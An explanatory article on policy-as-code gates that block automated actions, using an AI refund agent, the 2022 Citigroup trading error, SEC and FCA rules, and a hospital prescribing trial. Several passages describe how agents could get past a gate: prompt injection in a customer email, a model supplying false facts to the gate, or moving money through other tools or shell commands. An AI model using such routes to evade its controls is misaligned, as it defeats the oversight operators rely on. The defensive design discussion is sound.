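# Policy-as-code gates that block automated actions in regulated software

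## How a rule written in code closes an action path

A policy-as-code gate checks an action that software is about to take against a set of rules written as code, then either allows the action or blocks it. Brokers use gates to check orders bound for an exchange, and hospitals use them to check prescriptions. More recently, developers have used them to check the actions of AI agents. In an AI agent, a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses what to do next and does it by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, send an email or pay out money.

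Policy as code means that an organisation keeps its business or legal rules as executable text, separate from the application they govern, so that staff can version and test them like any other software. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) explain that this is needed because nobody can maintain fast-changing rules in firewall consoles and spreadsheets. Their example is the Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates a structured description of a request against rules written in a language called Rego (Amazon's Cedar is another such language) and returns a decision to the system that sent the request. The rules can block an action only if a gate enforces that decision.

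In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists such gates among twenty techniques for governing AI systems while they run, and found some version of them in the products of all four companies surveyed (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). But much of what Ansari lists for these companies is schema enforcement, which checks the format of a request, such as whether the amount is a number and the order reference is text. A schema cannot establish whose order it is, which requires a rule about the world outside the request and a source of facts to check it against.

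### One rule, three calls

Formally, a gate is a function. Its inputs are the proposed action, the action's arguments and the current state of affairs, and its output is one of two values:

gate(action, arguments, state) → allow or deny

Take a shop that lets an AI agent handle customer service. The agent may refund an order only if the order belongs to the customer in the conversation, the order is under 30 days old and the amount is at most 500 dollars. When the model sets out to pay a refund it produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function is the refund, the arguments are an order number and an amount, and the state includes the order's owner and date. In readable pseudocode the gate looks like this:

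```
# Decision point
decide(call, session):
    order = order_records.find(call.order_id)

    allow if  order.customer = session.customer
         and  today - order.date < 30 days
         and  call.amount <= 500

    otherwise deny

# Interception point
when the agent calls refund(order_id, amount):
    if decide(call, session) = allow:
        payments.send(order_id, amount)
    else:
        tell the agent "refund refused"
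```

The interception point catches the call and sends it to the decision point, which evaluates the rules and returns allow or deny. The interception point then carries out the call or stops it. NIST, the US standards body, separates the same two roles in its reference design for network security. Darapaneni and colleagues describe that design as having a "policy engine" that decides and a "policy enforcement point" that sits in the path of the data. Separating the roles lets one rule serve many interception points, but the handoff between the two components can fail. Shaw (2026) points out in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* that an interception point can garble a request to the decision point, for example by dropping an argument, or forward a call that the decision point has denied.

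The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The customer's identity comes from the login, and the order's owner and date come from the shop's records. These last three are trusted facts, meaning information that the gate takes from records or authenticated people and not from the model's output.

Suppose customer C-204 has logged in, and today is 20 June.

| Call | Owner on record | Order date on record | Decision |
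|---|---|---|---|
| refund(A17, 120) | C-204 | 8 June | allow |
| refund(B52, 120) | C-204 | 2 May | deny |
| refund(C09, 120) | C-204 | missing | deny |

The first order is 12 days old and meets all the conditions. The second is 49 days old, so it fails the age condition and the shop pays nothing, whatever the customer has told the model. The third order has no date, perhaps because someone lost it while moving records between databases. Its age can't be calculated, so the age condition is not true and the last line of the rule applies to the call.

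### Defaults and failures

That last line makes the rule a case of default deny: the gate refuses an action unless some rule permits it. Someone could write the same policy the other way round, as a list of prohibitions:

```
deny if order.customer is not session.customer
deny if today - order.date >= 30 days
deny if call.amount > 500
otherwise allow
```

When records are complete, the two versions make the same decision on every call. When the date is missing, the second prohibition never fires and the shop pays out. (Some programming languages silently convert an empty date to 1 January 1970, so the order looks decades old and is correctly refused, but only by accident.) The usual argument for default deny is that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so someone complains and it gets fixed, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something that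 should have been blocked and may never be noticed.

Each line of the second version is a forbid rule, which blocks a call while its condition holds. A precondition blocks a call until its condition holds. For example, it might block a refund until the customer has confirmed the amount. Real policies mix the two, and the choice matters most when the information needed to check the condition is missing, because a forbid rule then lets the call through and a precondition blocks it.

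In the third call, the date was missing but the gate still reached a decision. If the decision point has crashed, or the network in front of it is down, there is no decision, and someone must have settled in advance what the interception point does next. A gate that fails closed refuses the action, while one that fails open allows it. Operators should check which setting their gate uses. Oathpost, the governance layer for AI agents that Shaw built and tested, lets the call proceed and raises an alert by default. An operator who turns on enforcement there and changes nothing else has a gate that allows actions whenever the decision point can't be reached.

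Many gates also have an observe mode, in which the decision point evaluates every call and logs its decisions while the interception point lets everything through. Operators use it to see what a new rule would refuse before they enforce it. For the shop, a week in observe mode might reveal a few hundred orders with no date. Because the gate blocks nothing in this mode, it matters who can switch it on. In Shaw's system, the decision point reads the mode from the policy and ignores any mode the caller specifies.

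### Weaker controls that resemble a gate

The easiest way to limit refunds is to add a sentence to the agent's prompt, the standing text that the model reads before each conversation, such as "Do not refund orders older than 30 days." This makes the model less likely to request such a refund, but has no effect on what happens once it does request one. Models also read text from strangers, and a customer's email can contain instructions of its own, an attack known as prompt injection. Darapaneni and colleagues review the available defences, including filtering the input and ranking instructions by their source, and conclude that these reduce the problem without removing it.

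A second model can read each proposed call and judge whether it looks acceptable. This arrangement blocks actions if the interception point acts on the verdict, and it may be the only option for a rule that nobody can state precisely, such as "do not be rude to customers". It is a poor choice for the refund rule, because whether 49 is less than 30 has one right answer and using a model adds a chance of getting it wrong. The verdict can also change with irrelevant details. Shaw cites an experiment called ToolRosetta, which presented the same actions to five specialised guards, once as code calls and once as shell commands. For four of the five, the false alarm rate on one benchmark was 21 to 47 percentage points higher with shell commands, though guards built on frontier models stayed stable. A false alarm that stops an action is called a false block, meaning the refusal of something the policy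 permits.

Another reason to keep the check outside any model is that someone who retrains the model can strip out safeguards that depend on its behaviour. Ansari judges that controls in the provider's own gateway or policy engine may hold up better, but bases this on a rating exercise, not on attacks against working gates.

An alert notifies a staff member of a refund but lets it go ahead. A soft block is a warning that the proposer can click past, and a hard block is a refusal that the proposer cannot override. Financial regulators also use these terms for automated orders. A soft block works only if whoever receives the warning stops to think about it.

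An audit takes place after the money has gone, and can catch a forbidden refund only if something in the record looks wrong. A forbidden refund that executes without an error leaves the same log entry as a permitted one, and this silent violation can remain in the accounts until someone recomputes the order's age. Good records still help. Oathpost logs each decision before it returns the answer, and each entry contains a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the previous entry, so later changes to the log are detectable.

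Ordinary access control is the mechanism most similar to a gate, but it decides only whether a user or program may reach a resource. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, what the user did with that access was left to employment, training and law, because the user was a person. An agent with valid credentials for the refund tool passes the access check whether it refunds 50 dollars or 50,000.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

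The theory behind gates goes back at least to 1972, when a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers shared by people with different security clearances, assuming that one of the legitimate users was hostile. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) credits earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning for the idea. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to be analyzed and tested completely.

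Hardly anything on the market met these requirements. Anderson applied them to the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer whose hardware acted as a reference monitor of a sort by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson thought that even a failed break-in would have proved little, since the system's security would still be unknown. Similarly, a gate that has passed a few hundred tests may still be insecure.

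Security engineers call the second of Anderson's requirements complete mediation. It means that every access to every object is checked, including accesses during start-up, maintenance and crash recovery. It is also a reason to be wary of storing decisions for reuse. If the refund gate stores its "allow" for an order to save a database query next time, it will keep allowing refunds on that order after the thirtieth day.

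How much could a perfect monitor enforce? Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, answered the question in 2000 for monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has the past and the proposed step to go on, and nothing about the future. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The exact condition is that every violation becomes final after a finite number of steps. Write Γ for the set of executions that comply with the policy, σ for an execution, and σ[..i] for its first i steps. Then Γ is a safety property if

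σ ∉ Γ ⟹ there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

A refund on a 49-day-old order fits this definition because no later step can make the history compliant once the money has moved. Rules that depend on earlier actions also fit. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and the monitor needs to store only whether the program has read one.

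A gate cannot enforce a duty to act. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service that the seller must then provide. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing. The violation never becomes final, because the service might still come. Likewise, the shop's gate can refuse refunds that the shop does not owe, but it cannot make the agent pay the ones it does. A designer can partly enforce that duty with a precondition, such as barring the agent from closing a case until the refund has gone out, but an agent that abandons the conversation halfway still complies with that rule.

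A deadline looks like a way round this and turns out not to be. "Pay within 14 days" does have a moment at which the violation becomes final, so it counts as a safety property. A monitor still cannot enforce it, because halting a program does not halt the clock. (Schneider makes the point with a rule about how many seconds a user may wait for a resource.)

Real gates refuse one action and let the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitor terminates the whole program. Schneider found that adding the option of refusing a single action does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. A system can enforce policies outside that set if it can insert a missing action itself, such as issuing an overdue refund. It is then doing part of the agent's job as well as checking it, so someone has to check the actions it inserts.

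Ruling out more behaviour never breaks a safety property. For example, a gate that refuses every refund never violates the refund policy, so it would get a perfect score on any test that counts only violations. Tests therefore also need a separate count of false blocks.

### Four conditions for a closed path

An action path is any route by which a system can bring about a given effect, in this example paying money to a customer. A refund that the shop's policy forbids can go through in only four ways: the call never passed through a working gate (one that acts on its own denials), the gate returned no decision, the gate allowed the refund because the rule was wrong, or it allowed the refund because the facts were wrong. A closed path therefore has four conditions: coverage, meaning that every path to the effect passes through the gate; a correct rule; true facts; and safe failure, meaning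 that the gate fails closed. The refund example shows that a small fault can break any one of these conditions while the other three hold.

A gate on the refund tool checks only calls to that tool, and the agent may have other ways to move money. One tool might issue store credit, and another might correct the price of a past order and automatically return the difference. If the agent can also run commands on a machine that reaches the payment service, it can move money without any of these tools. Schneider described the same problem with the rule against sending messages. There may be many ways to send one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the rule works only if its definition of sending includes them all.

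One reason to put the interception point close to the effect, at the payment service, is that the paths converge there. The drawback is that less information is available. The payment service receives an amount and an account number, but may not receive anything that identifies the customer in the conversation. Shaw describes a similar trade-off between two of Oathpost's interception points. A wrapper inside the agent's own code receives every argument but no network destination, while a proxy on the network receives the destination but not the tool's definition.

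The rule above is incorrect because it allows the same purchase to be refunded more than once. For example, if a customer bought a coat for 450 dollars last week, the agent could refund 450 dollars and then refund another 450 dollars on a second request, since each call meets all three conditions. Whoever wrote the policy assumed that nobody would refund a coat twice, so they didn't include a condition to prevent it. The fix is to add the total already refunded to the state and cap that total at the price of the order.

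Comparing the code with the written policy would not have found this mistake, because the two match. Someone has to compare the policy with what the shop wants. Transcription errors also happen. If someone writes "<=" instead of "<", an order exactly 30 days old wrongly gets a refund. Errors in the other direction cause false blocks, which are easier to notice.

A gate also needs true facts to decide correctly. Suppose a programmer adds the order date to the refund tool's arguments to avoid a database query. The rule is still correct and every call still passes through it, but the model now supplies the fact that decides the case. If a customer writes that the order was placed last week, the model fills in last week's date, and a 49-day-old order becomes refundable. The customer may simply have misremembered. The same mistake is possible with identity. If the gate identifies the customer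 by a number typed into the chat, anyone who knows that number can claim refunds on someone else's orders.

The classical theory offers little help here because it assumes that the monitor's inputs are correct. Anderson's reference monitor presupposes that the system has positively identified every user, and Schneider's monitor presupposes input that is correct and complete. Using trusted facts, in the sense defined above, helps a gate act on true facts but does not guarantee it. If a clerk enters the wrong date, the gate will apply the rule to that date.

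A gate that fails open is unsafe when the order database goes down, because every refund goes through until the database comes back, even a 5,000-dollar refund on a stranger's order.

A request can itself cause the failure, even without an outage. Shaw found this in Oathpost's hook, the component that checks a coding agent's tool calls. When a call contained an integer of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, the hook could not convert the number and never consulted the decision point. Depending on the settings, the system then either refused the call without recording a decision, or did not stop it and only added one to a counter. The policy and the decision point were both correct. If a shop put its refund tool behind such a hook, a 17-digit order number would be large enough to cause this failure.

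Failing closed also stops honest customers from getting refunds while the database is down. The choice is still easy for the shop, because it can send a late refund on Monday but may never recover a wrong one. It is harder when the blocked action is urgent, as with a drug order in an emergency. Refusal may do more harm than the error it guards against, so the designer has to provide another route, such as a named person who can authorise the action while the gate is down.

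## Trading limits at Citigroup and the rules for automated orders

Brokers used gates on automated orders years before anyone used them on AI agents. On 2 May 2022, such gates let through part of a mistaken order at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the London trading firm of the American bank Citigroup. A trader meant to sell 58 million dollars of European shares but entered an order for 444 billion. The firm's hard blocks stopped more than half of it. The rest went to the system that sells shares on exchanges, and the firm sold 1.4 billion dollars' worth before the trader cancelled the order. In 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises markets and the treatment of customers, together fined the firm 61.6 million pounds. The PRA's *Final Notice*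 (2024) and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explain the fines and trace the order minute by minute through each of the firm's systems.

### From a typing mistake to a sale

Citigroup had received a request to sell futures on a global share index, and the trader was selling European shares to hedge part of the firm's exposure. It was a public holiday in Britain, and the spreadsheet tool that traders could use to work out such a basket of shares was unavailable. At 08:54 the trader therefore entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system, and picked a ready-made index of European shares. PTE accepts an order's size either in dollars or in index units. The trader meant to sell 58 million dollars' worth, or roughly 7,500 units at about 7,684 dollars each, but typed 58 million into the field for units. PTE created orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries, with a total value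 of 444 billion dollars.

The trader checked the order's value before clicking "Execute", but the field they looked at was wrong that morning. It multiplies the number of units by the index's closing price from the day before. The outside data feed that supplies this price was down, so PTE used −1 instead, and the field displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million. Multiplying by −1 changes only the sign, so anyone who had confused dollars with units would have seen the figure they expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the right total. Default deny could handle the missing order date in the shop's refund gate because the date stayed missing, but it doesn't help when a system replaces missing data with a value that looks valid, as PTE did.

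At 08:56 a window titled "Trade Limit Warning" opened. It listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were for hard blocks, which the PRA defines as "operational trading limits that cannot be overridden by individual traders". The rest were for soft blocks, which "may be overridden by an individual trader". The window had two buttons, one to cancel everything and one to override the soft warnings. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through the list, and PTE dropped the orders that had hit a hard block and kept the rest.

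A second window then appeared for final confirmation. According to the FCA, it showed that 291 orders remained, with a total value of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", and the orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic execution system.

The trader had chosen an algorithm that sells gradually over the day, following each stock's usual trading pattern. This limited the damage because CitiSmart never offered the whole amount to the market at once. Still, an index of European shares fell within five minutes to just over 4 percent below its previous close. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked another entry correctly. The trader expected a position of about plus 1.1 billion dollars but saw a short position of 800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15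 minutes after placing it. By then Citigroup had sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares, about 24 times the intended order. The firm lost 48 million dollars.

### How much each control stopped

The notices give several different amounts for what the controls stopped and what they let through. The amounts agree once they are matched to the stage at which each was counted, as the FCA does in its own breakdown:

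| Stage | Orders | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered in PTE | 349 | 444 |
| PTE's hard blocks refused | 58 | 248 |
| PTE passed to CitiSmart | 291 | 196 |
| CitiSmart refused at once | 7 | 7 |
| CitiSmart accepted | 284 | 189 |
| CitiSmart suspended during the selling | 242 | 163 |
| Open and never suspended | 42 | 24.6 |

PTE alone stopped 248 billion, which left 196 billion. Adding the seven orders that CitiSmart refused gives 255 billion stopped and 189 billion passed on. (Subtraction gives 26 billion for the last row. The missing 1.4 billion may be the shares already sold.)

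Many of CitiSmart's rejections and suspensions had little to do with the size of the order. It rejected the seven orders because data was missing or the market was closed for the holiday. Most of the later suspensions came from a limit on the rate of messages, and they began only after the selling had started. By the time the trader cancelled, CitiSmart had sold at least some shares from 283 of the 284 orders it accepted.

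### The hard blocks that London lacked

PTE had two hard limits for each stock in an order, $2 billion and 200 million shares. The 65 hard-block warnings came from only 58 orders, presumably because a few orders exceeded both limits.

A limit per stock does little to cap the basket. If a basket contains n orders and each may be worth up to L, the basket as a whole may be worth up to

n × L = 349 × 2 billion = 698 billion dollars

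The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about 1.3 billion dollars, well below the limit per stock, so the hard blocks caught only the largest orders. Three days later Citigroup cut the limit to 250 million dollars, and the PRA treats the size of the cut as a sign that the old limit had been far too high. But 349 orders at the new limit would still come to 87 billion dollars, so no sensible limit per stock could have prevented a very large mistaken basket by itself.

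The obvious remedy is a hard limit on the total value of the basket, which traders call the wave notional. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and in 2022 it stood at 4 billion dollars, less than a hundredth of the London order. Nobody had added the limit to the version of PTE that London used, so the rule did not cover every path to the market. Citigroup added the same limit in London 11 days after the incident.

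Both regulators conclude that this block would have stopped the entire basket. They are probably right, but neither discusses whether the block would have had the data to calculate the basket's value. London did have a soft block on the total value, set at 100 million dollars. The basket triggered it, but the market data it needed was missing that morning, so the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." This warning was also at the bottom of the list of 711. PTE evidently had another way to calculate the total, since the confirmation window displayed it moments later. A hard block that relied on the same data as the soft one would have had no total to compare with 4 billion. It would have stopped the basket only if its designer had made it fail safely, by refusing orders whose value it couldn't establish.

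London also lacked a hard block based on trading volume, which compares each order with the number of that company's shares traded on an average day. Citigroup had one, set at 95 percent of the daily average, for orders sent straight to exchanges and outside brokers. Orders sent through CitiSmart's algorithms had only a soft block, at 30 percent. There is some reason to set a looser limit for an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day, but an order close to a full day's volume will still move the price. The FCA found that the 95 percent limit would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had also applied to orders sent through the algorithms.

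The third gap was in price tolerance, a limit on how far the price may move from the trader's target before the system stops trading. PTE had no hard block on price movement for orders going to CitiSmart. CitiSmart could suspend an order once the stock's price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. On the day, the control suspended eight orders worth 2.4 billion dollars, and both regulators say a 5 percent setting would have reduced the amount sold. If the rule were kept as code, an emergency change like this one could carry an expiry date, after which the old value would return unless someone renewed the new one.

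None of these limits can directly detect a mistake. PTE had no record of what the trader meant to do, so its gate could block only orders that looked too large to be intentional. With a cap of 4 billion dollars, a trader could still sell 3.9 billion by accident, 67 times the amount intended here. A lower cap would catch smaller mistakes but would also block more legitimate trades. Researchers have studied the blocking of legitimate actions more closely in hospitals.

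### Why the warnings did not work

The regulators put much of the blame on the warning window. It mixed hard and soft blocks in one list, and traders could dismiss all the soft ones at once without reading them. The FCA called this poor design when it announced its fine.

The list of warnings was poorly designed, but a better one might not have prevented the error. The trader also clicked through the second window, which required no scrolling and displayed a total of 196 billion dollars, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Someone who has just dismissed a long list of warnings may well treat the next window as a formality, even when it shows the most important number.

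Traders at Citigroup were also used to dismissing warnings. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning about price limits in PTE and sent the orders on. The warning reflected a real fault, because a software update meant for clients' orders had also put price limits on the firm's own trades. The trader eventually noticed because the orders took so long to execute. When asked about the warning, the trader indicated that such messages were frequent because of problems with market data and price limits. The loss was small, but the incident shows how people who see false or trivial warnings learn to ignore the rest.

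A firm can find out whether this is happening by recording overrides and asking people to justify them. Citigroup's internal auditors had found in August 2020 that managers in the region did not monitor whether traders had good reason to override soft limits on order value, price or volume. In the same report, the auditors noted that a change to one limit was still waiting for the technology staff six months after the request.

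### Earlier failures of the same controls

The PRA also describes other weaknesses between 2018 and 2022 that help explain why it took the missing blocks so seriously. Several concern ways a hard block can fail without anyone overriding it.

The simplest way around a hard block is to change the limit. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders at Citigroup made about 985 changes to the maximum order value in a system that quotes prices to clients, and 31 of these raised it. The firm's policy required a risk committee to approve such changes, but the traders did not know this, and the system evidently did not stop them. A limit that traders can edit restrains them little more than a soft block does, but it can still count as a hard block because the definition only rules out overriding the block.

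Someone can also switch a check off by accident. In January 2021 Citigroup's business staff asked its programmers to disable some checks in the order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, because CitiSmart already ran the same checks earlier in the process. A bug in the change also disabled the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. Four months later the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's monitoring teams did, because the check that would have alerted those teams was off. By the time staff cancelled the original order by hand, the router had generated more than a million orders.

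A correct rejection can also lead to losses if people respond to it badly. In May 2018 a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup, which required equal buy and sell orders at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of 20 million euros. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected buy order, so they split it into two smaller orders and sent them again. The first, for 2 million shares, went through. The second missed the close, and nobody noticed the rejected sell order in time. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost 2.7 million dollars when the price fell back the next morning.

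The exchange's limit worked as written, but it applied to each order separately, so splitting the order was enough to get under it. The limit also did not link the purchase to the sale, although the purchase made sense only together with the sale. Citigroup later changed CitiSmart to check orders against the exchanges' limits and automatically keep them below.

### Testing and monitoring

Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time. A test could show that the limits in PTE or CitiSmart worked within that system, but no test followed a simulated order from entry to the point where it left the firm. The PRA gives the example of a tester who overrides a soft block in one system, as a careless trader might. No test covered what then happened to the order in the other systems or outside the firm.

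The order of 2 May passed through that gap. An end-to-end test could have entered a basket a thousand times too large, disconnected the price feed, overridden every soft warning, and counted the dollars that reached a simulated exchange. It would have exposed the invented price of −1, the soft block that could not determine the total, and the route without a hard limit on volume. It might also have found the bug of January 2021, which appeared in the router only after someone changed how the router shared work with CitiSmart. Shaw's tests of Oathpost apply a similar idea to AI agents by sending calls through several interception points.

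The remaining protection was staff monitoring alerts, which did not block orders. Within six seconds of receiving the orders, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts, one for each order it accepted, because every order was worth more than $25 million. The team that normally monitors these alerts was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually looks after orders from outside clients. That desk did not report the alerts. When European markets fell, its staff called trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, although the alerts on the firm's monitoring system linked all the orders to one Citigroup trader.

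A separate team used different software to monitor trading for signs of a disorderly market. That software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts CitiSmart had generated about suspended orders, which hid most of the order's value from the team. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply and followed up four hours later. A faster response by staff would have reduced the loss, but the index had already fallen 4 percent within five minutes, too quickly for an email to replace a block in PTE.

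### What trading rules require

The PRA based part of its fine on its rules for algorithmic trading. This was the first time it had enforced those rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers, one of whose members advised the PRA on the case. Rule 2.1 requires a firm to have effective systems and risk controls, suited to its business, that keep its trading within appropriate limits and stop it from sending mistaken orders. Rule 2.2(2) requires the firm to ensure its systems "are fully tested and properly monitored".

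Neither rule names a figure or mentions hard blocks. The PRA's stated expectations are more specific, and include "apposite hard blocks and appropriately calibrated threshold limits" in systems where traders enter orders. Firms still choose the limits, and they learn whether the PRA considers them appropriate from its supervisors or, after a failure, from a fine. The supervisors had contacted Citigroup several times. In August 2020 the PRA wrote to firms about the importance of automatic controls, including hard and soft blocks on large trades. Citigroup's reply in March 2021 admitted weaknesses on all 11 points the PRA had raised and listed 59 things to fix. Thirteen months later the London desk still had no hard limit on the value of a basket.

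American law specifies the mechanism more explicitly. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so through them. Brokers must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside appropriate limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. As in Britain, the broker chooses the figures for these limits. With narrow exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Because the rule requires rejection before an order reaches the market, a broker that relied on soft blocks alone would struggle to comply.

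Knight Capital, an American broker, was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule. It lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of the eight servers that routed customers' orders. Old code on that server kept sending orders after the customers' original orders had been filled, which turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades.

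Knight's case is almost the reverse of Citigroup's. The customers' orders were correct and small, so a size limit at the point of entry would have passed all of them. Knight needed a check at the exit that compared what the router was sending with what customers had asked for, and the SEC found that it didn't have one. Citigroup's runaway router of May 2021 was a similar fault, and a limit on the value of baskets in PTE would have done nothing about it either. A broker therefore needs gates at both ends. (Citigroup's New York desk introduced its limit on total value nine months after Knight's loss, though neither notice connects the two.)

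### AI agents in late 2026

These trading rules already apply to some AI agents. The definition of algorithmic trading that the PRA uses covers any trading in financial instruments where a computer algorithm decides such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. An AI agent that buys and sells shares for a firm fits that definition, so the firm needs limits on it under Rule 2.1. The market access rule applies to the broker's connection to the exchange, whether a person or a program composed the order. Neither set of rules covers an agent that pays a bill or arranges a loan, and regulators have mostly relied on general duties for such agents.

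The FCA has long said that it will not write special rules for AI, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports regulation that is neutral about technology and focused on outcomes. Firms complained that they could not tell how the existing rules applied to new uses, and a parliamentary committee asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, which lists the guidance's three main subjects as the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm advises companies to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide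 AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned that enforcement may follow, since the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 companies.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which followed on 24 November, deals with agents directly. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent. They must show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. The reference to stress is useful because Citigroup's controls that worked on an ordinary day failed on a holiday when a data feed was down.

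Firms also have to prepare for customers who use agents. According to Albu, a bank should work out how to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. A gate needs trusted evidence for all three, so it cannot rely on an agent's own statement that it has permission to spend 5,000 pounds. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all.

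According to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA has told firms that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Neither Albu's account nor Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) mentions a maximum amount, a requirement for hard blocks, or a rule about what a gate should do when data is missing. Firms have to settle these details of preventive limits themselves, as Citigroup did before 2022.

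Business Quarter reports that the FCA's separate advice to consumers describes two options, which are to approve each transaction or to let an agent operate within preset limits. Approving each transaction puts the customer in the position of Citigroup's trader, who faced 711 warnings. Approval should work better for someone who confirms one payment a week, but a customer whose agent makes dozens of small purchases will get used to clicking "OK". Preset limits do not depend on the customer's attention, but they need to cover total spending as well as each payment. Otherwise, an agent could make a thousand payments of 50 pounds without exceeding a 50-pound limit.

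American bank regulators have said less about agents. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve replaced their guidance on model risk, which tells banks how to check and control the models they rely on. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, quotes the new text as excluding generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) announces a plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems. The model risk guidance therefore has no instruction for banks to block an oversized payment approved by an agent, whereas a broker must have a gate that rejects an oversized order its agent sends to an American exchange.

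## Hard stops in hospital prescribing software

A hard block on drug orders can prevent a dangerous combination, but it can also keep patients from getting a drug they need. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania measured both effects in a randomised trial published in 2010. Their block sharply reduced repeat orders for two drugs that interact. It also delayed treatment for four patients, and the trial's ethics board ended it early.

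### The Philadelphia trial

The two drugs were warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Sulfamethoxazole slows the liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so warfarin builds up in the blood at a patient's usual dose and can cause serious bleeding. In an announcement from Penn Medicine, the university's hospital group, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions" known to matter.

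When someone ordered both drugs, a pharmacist at the hospital already phoned to warn them of the risk, but some clinicians prescribed the pair anyway. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial to test whether a block in the ordering software would work better. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the new block or the usual phone calls. The trial began in August 2006 and was due to last seven months.

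The researchers checked whether the clinician ordered the same drug again within ten minutes of an alert. For the control group, they counted the ten minutes from when an alert would have appeared.

| | New block | Phone calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

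The block roughly halved reordering, from 86.5 to 43 percent of alerts. Strom and Schinnar also report that the clinicians who met the block were 88 percent less likely to reorder, after adjustment for the type of clinician and other factors. That figure sounds more impressive because it describes odds. The unadjusted percentages give almost the same result:

(43 / 57) ÷ (86.5 / 13.5) ≈ 0.12

The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

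The ten-minute measure has two weaknesses. A pharmacist's call may well have come more than ten minutes after the order, in which case the table understates what the calls achieved. More importantly, the researchers counted every abandoned order as the desired response, even if the patient needed the drug.

### What "nearly" a hard stop meant

Hospitals call a hard block a hard stop. The researchers called theirs a "nearly hard stop" because it allowed exceptions. Penn Medicine describes the method for getting an exception as deliberately inconvenient.

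The alert stated that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. If the need was urgent, the clinician could phone the pharmacy to learn how to process the order. Clinicians could also proceed without involving a pharmacist by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. They did this for only seven alerts.

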